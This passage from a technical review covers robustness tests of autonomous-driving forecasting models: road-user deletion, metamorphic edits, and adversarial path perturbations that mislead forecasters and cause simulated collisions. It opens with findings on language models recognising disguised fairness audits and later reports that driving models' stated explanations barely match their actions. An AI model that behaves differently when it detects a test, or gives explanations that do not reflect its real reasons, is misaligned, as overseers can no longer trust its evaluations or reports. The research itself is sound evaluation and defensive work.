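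The wording of the question also affects how often models appear to recognise a test. When the question offered "a test of fairness" as one of several options, the models chose it for 70% of the disguised sets, but also for 74% of sets in which all the names came from the same group. An open question is therefore a better check. When asked an open question about an application shown on its own, the models never described it as a fairness test, so they are probably less likely to recognise an audit that presents one candidate at a time.

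## Removing road users to test motion forecasting

Testers need to know which road users are irrelevant before deleting them. Roelofs and colleagues collected people's judgments of which ones matter for part of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded driving. Several later studies reuse these labels, including any mistakes in them.

### From labels to deletions

Five people watched each scene as a 20-second clip and marked every vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian whose presence would influence a human driver in any way. They were instructed to include doubtful cases, and one vote was enough to label a road user causal. Roelofs and colleagues set the threshold this low because deleting a pedestrian who mattered, but whom all five people overlooked, may change the right answer, while a parked car wrongly marked as causal merely stays in the edited scene. About 24% of the causal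 road users got only one vote, so a majority rule would have deleted at least that many of them.

Even so, only 13% of the road users in an average scene were causal. They were 28 metres from the self-driving car on average, compared with 49 metres for all road users. Cyclists were the most likely to be causal, perhaps because they share the road with the car, while many vehicles are parked and many pedestrians are on the pavement.

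The researchers then made four edited versions of each scene by deleting:

- all non-causal road users
- a random selection of non-causal road users, as many as there are causal ones
- all stationary road users, meaning those that moved by no more than 0.1 metres, whatever their label
- all causal road users.

The researchers switched off the validity markers of the deleted road users and checked that each model ignored those users' data. They scored only the predictions for the self-driving car, because the labels identify only the road users that influenced that car. A companion edit in this test deletes the causal road users.

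### Why the average error hides most of the change

When the researchers deleted all non-causal road users, the average minADE of a model called MultiPath++ rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres. Two centimetres looks harmless, but the error had fallen in 43% of the scenes, and these gains cancelled most of the losses. Roelofs and colleagues therefore averaged the size of the change in each scene, ignoring its direction:

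Abs(Δ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ |minADE after the deletion in scene i − minADE before it|.

For MultiPath++ this was 0.141 metres, or 37.5% of the original error. The two averages also give the size of the gains and losses. Averaged over all scenes, the losses come to (0.141 + 0.019)/2 = 0.080 metres and the gains to 0.061. Dividing the losses by the 57% of scenes that got worse and the gains by the 43% that improved gives about 0.14 metres for both, so the average improvement was about as large as the average worsening. Most scenes changed by less than 0.1 metres, but a few changed by more than a metre, and some by as much as eight.

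The table shows the results for all six models. The last three columns give Abs(Δ) as a percentage of the original error.

| Model | minADE before | minADE after deleting all non-causal | All non-causal | Equal number of non-causal | All causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.395 | 37.5% | 16.4% | 40.6% |
| SceneTransformer | 0.250 | 0.265 | 26.8% | 9.3% | 27.1% |
| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.406 | 25.7% | 10.6% | 31.1% |
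| MultiPath++, predicts everyone | 0.900 | 0.945 | 25.1% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| SceneTransformer, predicts everyone separately | 0.305 | 0.328 | 26.6% | 8.2% | 29.7% |
| SceneTransformer, predicts everyone jointly | 0.493 | 0.504 | 34.5% | 10.3% | 42.0% |

Deleting all the non-causal road users shifted the error by 25 to 38%, nearly as much as deleting the causal ones. But there are almost seven times as many non-causal road users. When the researchers deleted equal numbers, deleting causal road users had two to four times the effect of deleting non-causal ones, so the models distinguished between the two groups to some extent.

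Roelofs and colleagues also compared the predictions with each other instead of with the recorded path. They drew a model's six predicted paths on a grid of half-metre squares, once for the original scene and once for the edited one, and computed

overlap = squares covered both times / squares covered at least once.

If each set of paths covers 300 squares and the two sets share 240, the overlap is 240/360 ≈ 0.67. A value of 1 means the paths cover the same squares as before. This score can change when minADE does not, for example if five of the six paths move but the one closest to the recorded path does not. It does not account for the probability of each path or the speed along it. By this score, too, the models were least sensitive to the smaller non-causal deletion.

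### Possible causes, and training with deletions

A model may overfit by learning accidental patterns in its training data, such as a link between a distant car park and a certain manoeuvre. Roelofs and colleagues found that models were more sensitive to the deletions when trained past the point of best accuracy on new scenes. In one scene, an overtrained MultiPath++ predicted that the car would slow down needlessly after other road users were removed.

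Nearly empty scenes may also be rare in the training data, which would explain why sensitivity grew with the share of road users deleted. Another possibility is that a model infers where the road goes from the traffic on it, even though it has a detailed map. After one deletion, MultiPath++ predicted right turns in the middle of a straight road.

A fourth explanation is that training rewards a model for its best path and doesn't require the six paths to cover every manoeuvre. A model can therefore use several of them for different speeds on the same route, and deleting a road user can be enough to remove a turn from the six. These explanations are compatible, and part of the evidence for them comes from scenes that the researchers picked because the predictions had changed so much.

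One remedy is to delete road users during training. The training scenes had no causal labels, so Roelofs and colleagues first deleted stationary road users at random, each with 10% probability. For the MultiPath++ model that predicts everyone's motion, Abs(Δ) fell from 0.226 to 0.183 metres and the ordinary error from 0.900 to 0.819. Deleting moving road users as well helped less and raised the ordinary error to 0.948. They then moved about 30,000 labelled scenes into the training data and deleted only non-causal road users. Abs(Δ) fell from 0.150 to 0.138 metres, but only from 38% to 37% of the original error.

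More training data helped more than training with deletions did. The same kind of model had an Abs(Δ) of 0.448 metres when trained on a tenth of the data, about twice the value when trained on all of it. Training with deletions also relies on the labels being correct, because it teaches the model to predict the recorded path for the emptier scene. If a deleted road user did influence the driver, the model learns to ignore a relevant road user.

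### Indirect influence and group effects

In *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023, revised 2025), Rahimi, Luan and colleagues argue that the Waymo labels miss two kinds of influence. One is indirect influence, as when an elderly pedestrian makes a second pedestrian change course, which forces a third to slow down. The Waymo labellers did not have to trace such chains. In a queue of five cars ahead of the self-driving car, for example, they had to mark only the nearest.

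If the tester deletes the other four road users, the nearest car keeps the second or so of past motion that the model receives, but the scene no longer contains any reason for that car to brake later. If the self-driving car stopped behind it in the recording, the path counted as correct still includes a stop that even a perfect model could not predict.

The other kind is joint influence, because people judged the road users one at a time but the test deletes them together. Removing any one person from a crowded pavement may not affect a driver, but the driver might well go faster if they all disappeared. A model that predicted this would be right, but the test would count the change against it. This is less likely to happen with two pedestrians who block a lane. Removing one changes nothing and removing both clears the road, but labellers would presumably have marked both, since each plainly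 influences the driver.

To measure influence directly, Rahimi and colleagues used a simulator called ORCA, in which pedestrians walk towards their goals and avoid collisions. They ran each scene twice, with and without a given neighbour i, and measured the average distance Eᵢ between the target agent's two paths. Neighbours with an effect below 0.02 were non-causal and those with an effect above 0.1 were causal. A causal neighbour that the target agent never saw was an indirect one. The researchers then compared Eᵢ with the distance Êᵢ between the model's two predicted paths:

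error for neighbour i = |Êᵢ − Eᵢ|.

For six models, the average error was 0.02 to 0.05 on non-causal neighbours, 0.33 to 0.72 on direct causal ones and 0.35 to 0.72 on indirect ones. The errors on non-causal neighbours were about a tenth as large as those on causal ones, and smaller still for most models. Rahimi and colleagues conclude that forecasting models are already fairly robust to irrelevant neighbours, and that their greater weakness is underestimating causal neighbours, especially indirect ones.

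The comparison favours this conclusion because a model that ignored all its neighbours would have almost no error on the non-causal ones and a large error on the others. The errors on non-causal neighbours are also not negligible. Each comes from deleting a single pedestrian, yet they amount to 8 to 18% of the models' ordinary prediction error. Roelofs and colleagues found shifts of 8 to 16% after the smaller non-causal deletion, but they measured the change in error, which can be smaller than the movement of the path.

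The simulated scenes also differ from the Waymo scenes, which makes Rahimi and colleagues' result weak evidence against the 25 to 38% found on Waymo scenes. The simulated scenes contained on average 8.35 direct causal neighbours and only 1.31 non-causal ones, whereas 87% of the road users in a Waymo scene are non-causal. They had no lanes or parked cars, so a model could not have used traffic as a substitute for a map. Each pedestrian had only one possible future. Rahimi and colleagues also deleted one road user at a time, which they acknowledge is a simplified setting, while the main Waymo test may delete dozens, whose small effects could add up.

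Their case against the labels is stronger. In the simulator, the target agent often changed its path when more than two neighbours were removed, even though removing any one of them alone did not change it. Nobody can rerun a recorded Waymo scene to find out how often this happens in real traffic. A tester could remove non-causal road users in groups of increasing size and ask people to judge each resulting scene as a whole. Until someone does, the results for the smaller deletion are easier to trust than those for the full deletion.

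Rahimi and colleagues also trained models on real and simulated scenes together. When they deleted non-causal neighbours in training, the error for real pedestrians was 0.508 metres, no better than the 0.507 metres from adding the simulated scenes alone. Their method, which trains a model to react more strongly to neighbours with larger effects, reduced the error to 0.494 metres.

### Which neighbours help a prediction

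Human labels describe who influenced the driver, not who influences a model. To find out the latter, Jost and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a team's winnings among its members. Suppose that a model predicts a car's path with a cyclist and a parked car nearby, and that its error depends on which of them it sees (the figures are invented):

| The model sees | Error |
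|---|---|
| Neither | 2.0 m |
| The cyclist | 1.2 m |
| The parked car | 2.2 m |
| Both | 1.6 m |

Adding the cyclist lowers the error by 0.8 metres if the parked car is missing and by 0.6 if it is there. The cyclist's Shapley value is the average, −0.7. Adding the parked car raises the error by 0.2 metres without the cyclist and by 0.4 with it, so its value is +0.3. The two values sum to −0.4, the change in error from adding both.

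Shapley values also handle the two pedestrians who block a lane. Deleting either one alone changes nothing, so neither would seem to matter if they were only deleted one at a time. Averaging over both orders of deletion gives each half the credit. With 24 neighbours there are about 17 million combinations, so Jost and colleagues estimated the values from random orders. Their main error measure also accounted for the probability that the model gave to each path.

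On nuScenes, another driving dataset, the model QEANet had an average minADE of 1.116 metres with no neighbours, 1.053 with all of them and 0.961 with only the helpful ones. The harmful neighbours thus cancelled more than half of the possible gain. But some of this gain comes from hindsight, because the researchers used the recorded path to pick the helpful neighbours. Even if each neighbour changed the prediction at random, some changes would happen to reduce the error, and keeping only the neighbours that caused them would look like an improvement.

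The harm was much smaller on Waymo scenes, where a model called MTR had an error of 0.893 metres without neighbours, 0.700 with all of them and 0.695 with only the helpful ones. Neighbours clearly helped the model, and the harmful ones added half a centimetre to its error.

Jost and colleagues also trained five copies of QEANet with the same design and data but different random seeds. Each copy was consistent when rerun, but the copies agreed on which neighbours were helpful only about as often as chance would predict. MTR showed a similar pattern when the researchers compared it with the human labels. Causal road users were only slightly more likely than chance to help all five copies, and non-causal ones were no more likely than chance. Testing one trained copy may therefore reveal little about which road users will mislead another.

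Older models had the opposite problem of hardly using the target agent's neighbours. *You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) computed Shapley values for several models on standard datasets of pedestrians and traffic, and found that the models relied almost entirely on the target agent's own past. The models did use neighbours on recordings of sports players, who react to each other constantly.

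### An information bottleneck

Jost and colleagues added an *information bottleneck* to make models more selective. During training, it penalises the model for passing on information about the neighbours, so that ideally the model keeps only what helps the prediction. This method needs no causal labels. The table shows Abs(Δ) on Waymo scenes as a percentage of the original error, for MTR and a second model, EDA.

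| Model | Non-causal deleted | Causal deleted |
|---|---|---|
| MTR | 12.7% | 61.7% |
| MTR with bottleneck | 11.6% | 58.1% |
| EDA | 17.0% | 72.7% |
| EDA with bottleneck | 14.8% | 65.6% |

The bottleneck made both models less sensitive to every deletion, but hardly more selective. MTR reacted 4.9 times as strongly to causal deletions as to non-causal ones without the bottleneck and 5.0 times as strongly with it. For EDA, the ratio rose from 4.3 to 4.4. MTR's 1.1-point improvement on non-causal deletions is also smaller than the standard deviation between its training runs (1.7 points). Both models became slightly more accurate on the original scenes, but which neighbours helped still varied between copies of MTR.

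### Why these figures are not comparable with those of 2022

The drop from 25–38% in 2022 to 13–17% is not good evidence that models have become less sensitive to irrelevant road users, because the two studies tested different models and the set-up alone can change the result a great deal. In *Curb Your Attention*, Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues (2024) also deleted all non-causal road users for MTR and measured a shift of 21.5%. When they trained MTR on 20% of the data, as Jost and colleagues did, and had it predict other road users too, the shift was 19.5%. Jost and colleagues got 12.7% for the same model with the same labels.

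One possible reason is that the percentages are relative to each model's original error. In the 2022 study, the MultiPath++ model that predicted everyone had a larger Abs(Δ) than the one that predicted only the self-driving car (0.226 against 0.141 metres). Its percentage was smaller (25.1% against 37.5%) because its original error was more than twice as large. Jost and colleagues give only percentages for this test, so readers can't tell whether the shift in metres was also smaller. The 2022 study found that the amount of training data matters too.

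A newer benchmark is even harder to compare. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) held out the 15% of scenes with the most non-causal road users and trained four models on the rest. They then deleted those road users from the held-out scenes and tested the models on the edited scenes. Average minADE was 23 to 35% higher than on ordinary scenes. The comparable figure in the 2022 study is the rise in average error, which was only 2 to 8%, and not the average size of the changes. The increase in *ControlledShifts* also combines the effect of the deletions with the difficulty of the scenes. A simple model that saw only the self-driving car's own past did 6% worse on the same scenes, although the deletions could not have affected its input.

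### Models that ignore other road users

Ahmadi and colleagues built a forecasting model that estimates which neighbours influence the target agent and ignores the rest. Deleting the non-causal road users changed its error by 16.0% when it kept 20% of the possible links between road users, and by 9.9% when it kept 4%. But its error without deletions was higher with 4% of the links (0.389 metres) than with 20% (0.362 metres), and MTR's was lower than both (0.339 metres). Ahmadi and colleagues therefore advise testers to judge robustness together with how much a model relies on other road users.

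In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) included this check in a test of six systems that plan a car's path from camera images. They erased one pedestrian from each image and used a program to repaint the background. A separate detection program found the pedestrian in all the original images and in 8.5% of the edited ones. The researchers also pasted repainted patches onto empty road, and estimated from this that the repainting itself accounted for 5 to 17% of an erasure's effect.

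If a plan made without the pedestrian stays at least a metre clear of them, the pedestrian's presence shouldn't change the plan. Yang and colleagues scored systems on this from 0 to 1, with a pass mark of 0.8. A system that couldn't see pedestrians at all would score 1. Two systems they tested, SimLingo and LTF, scored 0.44 and 0.78.

They therefore also looked at 787 cases in which the plan the system made without the pedestrian came within a metre of where the pedestrian then walked. Seeing the pedestrian made the system keep a clearly greater distance in only 15 of these cases (1.9%). In this test, small changes to a plan are poor evidence of good judgment. The result may understate what the systems can do on the road, because each plan covered only 2.5 seconds, the researchers set many of the starting speeds themselves, and the systems could not correct their plans a moment later.

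The same technique can test whether a system's stated reasons are its real ones. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, studied models that write a short explanation before they plan a path. They erased the object that a model had named as its reason and ran the model again. A deleted car's shadow or the red glow of its tail lights can still reveal its presence, so they chose a repainting method that also removes such traces and discarded images in which any remained. These tests, together with others in which they edited the explanations, indicated that the explanations were only weakly linked to the driving.

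### More than one right path

Even with perfect causal labels, the recorded path would be only one of several correct ones, a problem that is unusual in tests of text classifiers. If the driver turned right at a junction and a deletion makes the model predict an equally sensible left turn instead of a right turn, the minADE rises, although the same change would have lowered it if the driver had turned left. This may be one reason why the error fell in 43% of scenes, and why it fell about as often after the causal road users were removed.

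The error can therefore drop even when the model fails the test, and rise even when its new predictions are reasonable. The overlap score doesn't depend on which way the driver went, but it can exaggerate small shifts. A path that moves sideways by half a metre may share no squares with the old one, though the shift hardly matters on the road. Reporting both measures makes it easier to tell a small shift from a predicted turn that has disappeared.

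Testers could also use human ratings to check whether deleting a road user changed the label. For *WOD-E2E* (2025), a Waymo dataset of rare and difficult situations, people rated three possible paths in each scene on a scale up to 10, where 6 is the lowest score for a safe and feasible path. A survey, *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), explains that a score based on these ratings measures agreement with human preferences instead of with the recorded path. The ratings apply to the original scenes, but a tester could also show raters the edited scene and ask which of the model's predictions from before and after the deletion would be acceptable there. If the raters accept different paths than they did for the original scene, the deletion probably changed the label.

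## Altering paths, maps and sensor data in driving tests

Besides deleting road users, testers can rotate the whole traffic scene, disturb the sensor data, change a vehicle's past path or redraw the road. Rotating the scene preserves the label because the driver's recorded path rotates with everything else, but redrawing the road does not, because a path driven along a straight road is wrong once the road bends.

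### Moving, mirroring and resizing the scene

Suppose that a car's last three positions, in metres, are (0, 0), (5, 0) and (10, 0), and that a model predicts (15, 0), (20, 1) and (25, 3), a gentle drift to the left. If the tester adds 100 to every x in the scene, the prediction must become (115, 0), (120, 1) and (125, 3). A quarter turn anticlockwise sends each point (x, y) to (−y, x). The past positions become (0, 0), (0, 5) and (0, 10), and the prediction must become (0, 15), (−1, 20) and (−3, 25). With T for the shift or turn, the rule is

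f(T(x)) = T(f(x)).

Rotating the scene also rotates the recorded path and preserves distances, so minADE must stay the same. The tester has to rotate the map, the other road users, and all headings and velocities too. A car whose heading did not rotate with its position would seem to drive sideways.

Some models pass this test by construction, because they measure everything from the target agent's own position and heading. *SHARP* (Prutsch, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model. Only rounding should change the result for these models, so a larger difference points to a programming error.

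A mirrored American street has traffic on the left, and a model that has only seen traffic on the right may fail there. The mirrored path is still the right answer, but the failure is better evidence of where the model is fit for use than of how it handles irrelevant details in its input.

This matters less with pedestrians. In *Evaluating Human Trajectory Prediction with Metamorphic Testing*, Spieker, Belmecheri and colleagues (2024) mirrored and resized scenes filmed by drone on the Stanford campus. Resizing changed the map's resolution but not the distances on the ground. They tested YNet, a model that draws 20 possible paths at random, so its predictions differ between runs even when the scene is unchanged.

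The researchers compared two sets of paths using the *Wasserstein distance*, which pairs each path in one set with a path in the other so that the total distance is as small as possible. If two paths end 0 and 4 metres from the kerb in one run, and 1 and 6 metres from it in another, the best pairing is 0 with 1 and 4 with 6, which gives a total of 3 metres, compared with 9 for the other pairing. The researchers ran YNet eight times on each original scene and measured the distances between those runs. They then ran it on the edited scene and recorded a violation if its distance from an original run differed significantly from the distances between the original runs. If the distances between the original runs average 1.0 metres with a standard deviation of 0.2, anything above about 1.4 metres is a violation.

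| Edit | Violations, 4.8-second forecasts | Violations, 30-second forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored vertically | 61.0% | 33.6% |
| Mirrored horizontally | 61.9% | 33.6% |
| Resized | 71.1% | 44.1% |

An edit with no effect would produce violations about 5% of the time, so YNet is clearly sensitive to these edits. The lower rates for long forecasts don't show that it is less sensitive over 30 seconds, because its paths probably vary more from run to run at that length, which widens the tolerance.

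For the short forecasts, the average error of all 20 paths changed significantly in 65 to 76% of comparisons, but the error of the best path (minADE) changed significantly in only 26 to 36%. A tester who looked only at minADE would have missed more than half of the changes.

### Noisy positions and lost tracks

Errors in measuring a vehicle's position don't change what the vehicle did, so the recorded future remains the right answer. But the noise has to resemble a real sensor's, and the size of the position error isn't enough to judge that. If each position is off by a random 0.2 metres and positions are half a second apart, the speed computed from two neighbouring positions is off by about 0.6 metres per second. At ten positions per second, the speed is off by 2.8 metres per second and the computed acceleration by about 49 m/s², or five times gravity. Real tracking software smooths out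 much of this jitter.

Jost and colleagues added random noise to the paths in nuScenes at two levels, the second twice as strong as the first. They tested the models QEANet and LAformer and measured Abs(Δ), the average size of the change in error, as a percentage of the original error. It roughly doubled with the noise, from 0.75% to 1.48% for QEANet and from 1.06% to 2.06% for LAformer. Their information bottleneck reduced LAformer's figures to 0.35% and 0.71%. All of these are far below the 13 to 17% they measured after deleting non-causal road users, although that test used other models and another dataset.

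Tracking software can also lose a car behind a lorry and treat it as a new car when it reappears. SHARP processes the scene in one-second pieces and uses the tracker's identity numbers to link the pieces that belong to each road user. Prutsch and colleagues replaced 80% of these links with random ones. The average minADE rose only from 0.63 to 0.65 metres, and the error at the end of the path from 1.19 to 1.23 metres.

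This is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears, because the links contributed little. A version of the model without them had an end-of-path error of 1.22 metres, so even useless links could do little harm. With eight seconds of history instead of five, the links matter more (the error is 0.48 metres with them and 0.66 without), so corrupting them would be a harder test. The edit also left the positions within each one-second piece intact, whereas a real tracking error can mix up two vehicles' positions.

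### Camera images, laser scans and tolerances

A tester can also edit the raw sensor data and run the whole driving system. Rain on a camera lens doesn't move the road, so the right steering angle stays nearly the same. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) presented an early tool for such tests. The tool edits camera images, for example by adding rain or blur, and allows the steering angle to vary within a certain tolerance. It also looks for images that activate as many of the network's neurons as possible, to exercise different parts of the network's logic.

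A tolerance is necessary because a steering angle of 3.1° instead of 3.0° is not a fault. Suppose that a tester edits 1,000 images. On 900 of them the model copes, and its angle changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1°. On the other 100 it really fails, and the angle changes by 6° on average, with a standard deviation of 2°. If both kinds of change follow a bell curve, the tester can expect these results:

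| Tolerance | False alarms | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1° | 286 | 1 |
| 2° | 41 | 2 |
| 3° | 2 | 7 |
| 4° | 0 | 16 |

The best limit depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. In practice nobody knows the two distributions beforehand, so the tester has to look at a sample of changes near the limit.

One way to choose a starting tolerance is to use the spread between reruns, as Spieker and colleagues did. This works for models whose outputs vary between runs, but a steering network that always returns the same angle for the same image would get a tolerance of zero. Another way is to use the model's usual error on unedited images, but a less accurate model then gets a larger tolerance, which makes the test easier to pass.

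A tolerance based on an error's consequences avoids both problems. If the front wheels of a car with 2.8 metres between its axles are 1° off, the car drifts about a metre sideways over 18 metres, which takes 1.2 seconds at 54 km/h. An error of this size that lasts a second may take the car out of its lane, but it hardly matters if the system corrects it at the next image, so the tester should apply the limit to a sequence of images, not to each image separately.

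Weather edits can also be too strong. In dense artificial fog, the road still bends the same way, but no driver could see the bend, and the right response would be to slow down. The original steering angle is then a poor standard for judging the system.

The rule is different for systems that detect obstacles, which should detect the same obstacles when the brightness of part of a scene changes. Zhang, Towey and colleagues (2023) tested Apollo, an open-source driving system, this way in *Metamorphic Testing Harness for the Baidu Apollo Perception-Camera Module* and found that it detected obstacles inconsistently.

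LiDAR scanners measure distances with laser pulses and return a cloud of points. If a tester adds a few stray points well outside the area where the car can drive, the system should still detect every obstacle inside that area. The test allows new detections outside the area, because they may be a reasonable response to the added points. Metamorphic tests with altered LiDAR data have exposed previously unknown faults in Apollo's obstacle detection.

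Here the tolerance applies to the detector's confidence score. If the system reports only objects that score above 0.50, a pedestrian whose score drops from 0.51 to 0.49 is no longer reported. Ignoring such borderline cases would remove many trivial failures from the count, but it could also hide a failure to detect an obstacle that matters.

### Reshaping a past path

Adding noise to a vehicle's recorded path imitates measurement error. A tester can instead change the path itself slightly, as if the vehicle had driven differently. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) searched for the small changes that most mislead a forecasting model. These changes represent someone driving near a self-driving car along a carefully chosen path.

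By default, no position could move by more than a metre. Lanes in the data are about 3.7 metres wide and cars about 1.7 metres, so a car in the middle of its lane has a metre to spare on either side. Speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration had to stay within three standard deviations of the dataset's average. If a proposed change Δ broke a limit, the program shrank it to θ · Δ, using the largest θ between 0 and 1 that satisfied every limit. For example, if a car accelerates at 1 m/s², the change adds 4 m/s² and the limit is 3 m/s², θ is 0.5.

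Over ten combinations of model and dataset, the search raised the average prediction error by 167%. In 62% of cases, the prediction moved by more than half a lane's width on average. In city traffic, changes of at most 0.2 metres still raised the error by 86%. Removing some or all of the other vehicles did not change the error under attack, so the altered path was responsible.

The limits were too loose, however. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *AdvDO*, point out that accelerations computed from the nuScenes data exceed 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can manage. The recorded positions are half a second apart, which is too far apart for good estimates of acceleration. AdvDO therefore works in two steps:

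1. It reconstructs a dense path that passes through the recorded positions and that a real car could drive.
2. It changes the car's acceleration a and curvature κ at each moment, and computes the new path from them. Curvature is one divided by the radius of the turn.

Speed v and heading h follow from

v(t+1) = v(t) + a(t) · Δt

h(t+1) = h(t) + v(t) · κ(t) · Δt.

Here Δt is the time step. The search uses gradients to raise the prediction error and penalizes impossible driving, collisions and straying from the original path. The table shows the average prediction error in metres. For AdvDO, the tester fixes the car's state (its position, speed and heading) either at the present moment or at the start of the recorded past.

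| Model | Unedited | Earlier search | Earlier search, realistic limits | AdvDO, present fixed | AdvDO, start fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer | 1.83 | 2.34 | 1.88 | 2.23 | 3.39 |
| AgentFormer, no map | 2.20 | 2.66 | 2.20 | 2.54 | 3.81 |
| Trajectron++ | 1.88 | 2.53 | 1.93 | 2.48 | 3.20 |
| Trajectron++, no map | 2.10 | 2.76 | 2.17 | 2.49 | 3.58 |

With realistic limits, the search by Zhang and colleagues found almost nothing. AdvDO also used realistic limits and found much larger errors, so the earlier search had missed them.

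Some of these errors may not be the model's fault. When only the start is fixed, the car may reach the present moment in a different place or at a different speed. A car that is now going 2 metres per second faster will be 12 metres further on after six seconds if it keeps that speed. Predicting this is reasonable, but the test counts it as an error because it compares the prediction with the original recording. Fixing the present state removes this problem, and the error then rises by 15 to 32% instead of 70 to 85%. The smaller figures are better evidence that the models rely on irrelevant details of the past.

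A car's past path can hold clues about what it will do next, even when its present state is held fixed. If a car has been edging towards the next lane, a human driver would suspect that it may be about to change lanes. Cao and colleagues asked people to check the altered paths, and these reviewers judged that only 4.4% broke traffic rules. It would be more relevant to show people the altered past and ask them what the car will do next.

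The difficulty largely disappears in a security test. If a driver edges sideways on purpose to mislead the model and then drives straight on, the label is still right because it records what the driver did. The same result can therefore be a valid finding about attacks but weak evidence that the model is brittle in ordinary traffic.

### Bending the road

Changing the map goes further, because the recorded path no longer fits. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, took scenes from Argoverse, a dataset recorded in Pittsburgh and Miami, and bent the road ahead of the car. With x for the distance ahead and y for the distance to the side, each point of the road moves to

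(x, y + f(x − b)),

where f is zero up to the border b, five metres ahead. In one of their bends, f(d) = 0.002 · d³ for the first ten metres beyond the border, after which the road runs straight on in its new direction. At ten metres it has moved 2 metres sideways and points about 31° away from the old direction. Other versions add a second turn the opposite way or make the road wavy.

A car may be going too fast for the new bend. The highest speed at which tyres can hold a turn of radius R is

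v_max = √(μ · g · R),

where μ is the friction coefficient, which they set to 0.7, and g is gravity. For a radius of 20 metres this gives 11.7 metres per second, or 42 km/h. If the car's recorded past was faster than the limit, the researchers slowed it down.

Nobody had driven the bent road, so instead of comparing the predicted path with a label, the test checked whether the path stayed on the road. The search tried up to 60 versions of each scene and kept the one with the worst prediction.

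| Model | Scenes with a prediction off the road, original | Scenes with a prediction off the road, bent |
|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | 1% | 66% |
| WIMP | 1% | 63% |
| DATF | 2% | 82% |
| Simple lane follower | 0% | 0% |

The last row is a control, a program that follows the centre of the lane and respects the car's physical limits. It never left the road, so the bent roads were drivable. The researchers also searched maps of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for similar places and found real roads where LaneGCN failed.

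The 66% is a worst-case figure for fairly sharp bends. With the mildest bends, LaneGCN left the road in 8% of scenes. Training on bent roads reduced the figure for the full range of bends from 66% to 46% without raising the error on ordinary scenes.

Bahari and colleagues suspect that the models learned to rely on the car's past motion and neglect the map, since past motion is enough to predict future motion in most of the training scenes. If so, this is over-invariance, because the predictions hardly changed when the road did.

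Staying on the road is only a minimum requirement, since a prediction that swerves between lanes or stops for no reason still meets it. The researchers also counted collisions with other vehicles, which occurred in 0.55% of the original scenes and 1.68% of the bent ones.

Testing models on real roads kept out of training avoids the problem of the missing label, because the data include a path that someone actually drove. For one of the three tests in *ControlledShifts*, Navarro and colleagues grouped Waymo scenes by road layout, kept the most distinctive groups out of training and tested the models on those. Another test holds back the riskiest scenes for the self-driving car, and the third is the deletion test described earlier. The table shows how errors changed from familiar to held-out scenes, averaged over five models. A collision here means that a predicted path came within 0.25 metres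 of another road user's recorded path.

| Held-out scenes | Error at end of path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| Many non-causal road users, deleted | +21.1% | −21.9% |
| Riskiest scenes | +10.9% | +25.6% |
| Distinctive road layouts | +13.0% | −5.4% |

The two measures disagree in two of the three tests. After the deletions, a predicted path probably has fewer road users to hit, so a lower collision rate doesn't show that predictions improved. The distinctive layouts were mostly long straight roads, where paths seldom cross. Harder scenes may explain part of the other increases in error, as with the deletion test.

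Navarro and colleagues compare models across tests using two scores, "quality" and "stability". Each score is the geometric mean of two ratios, one for familiar scenes and one for held-out scenes, where each ratio is a reference error divided by the model's own error. This penalises uneven performance, since ratios of 4 and 1 give a score of 2 rather than their ordinary average of 2.5. For quality, the reference is a simple model that sees only the car's own past, and for stability it is the same model trained and tested on randomly split scenes. The two scores ranked the models in nearly opposite orders. AutoBot had the lowest stability score but also the lowest collision rates, so anyone choosing a model by how little it deteriorates would have rejected it.

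### From prediction errors to collisions

All of these tests measure predictions, but how the car drives is what matters on the road. *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (2024) reviewed 17 papers and found that most used the average error or the error at the end of the path, and that neither shows how an attack would affect a driving system.

On the random selection in *ControlledShifts*, the more accurate model had the higher collision rate. Wayformer's predictions ended 2.3 metres from the true position and produced a collision in 6.1% of scenes. The simple model, which was given no information about other road users, was off by 10.7 metres but produced a collision in only 4.6%. These collisions are between a predicted path and a recorded one, not between actual cars.

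To get closer to real driving, Cao and colleagues connected the forecasting model to two planners, programs that choose the car's own path. One follows fixed rules, and the other computes the path with the lowest penalty score. In an open-loop test, the car follows one six-second plan to the end. In a closed-loop test, it makes a new plan every half-second, so it can correct mistakes. The table gives the number of scenes, out of 150, in which the car crashed or left the road under attack.

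| Planner and outcome | Open loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, collision | 26 | 12 |
| Lowest cost, collision | 10 | 7 |
| Lowest cost, off the road | 43 | 23 |

Replanning roughly halved most of these numbers. The rule-based planner never left the road because it keeps to the middle of the lane, but this also prevented it from dodging an oncoming car, so it collided more often. The damage from a bad prediction therefore depends heavily on the planner. The attack raised prediction errors by 70% or more, but collisions followed in only 5 to 8% of scenes in the closed-loop test.

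An error far from the car's route does little harm, so one measure weights errors by their effect on the planner. The same attack raised the average error by 40 to 53% on this measure.

Even the closed-loop figures have a weakness, because the other vehicles followed their recorded paths whatever the self-driving car did. In one case, the attack made the car stop and the vehicle behind ran into it, a crash that an attentive driver might have avoided. Real drivers could also react badly and cause crashes that don't occur in the replay.

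Such edits may cause hard braking more often than a crash. Zhang and colleagues describe a car driving alongside the self-driving car. Changing the other car's path by at most half a metre shifted its predicted path sideways by 1.27 metres, compared with 0.18 metres without the changes, so it seemed to be changing lanes. Under Apollo's planning logic, the self-driving car would brake at 12 m/s², harder than its software allows in normal driving. Training the model to resist such changes only reduced the shift to 0.91 metres, but it halved the required braking to 6 m/s².

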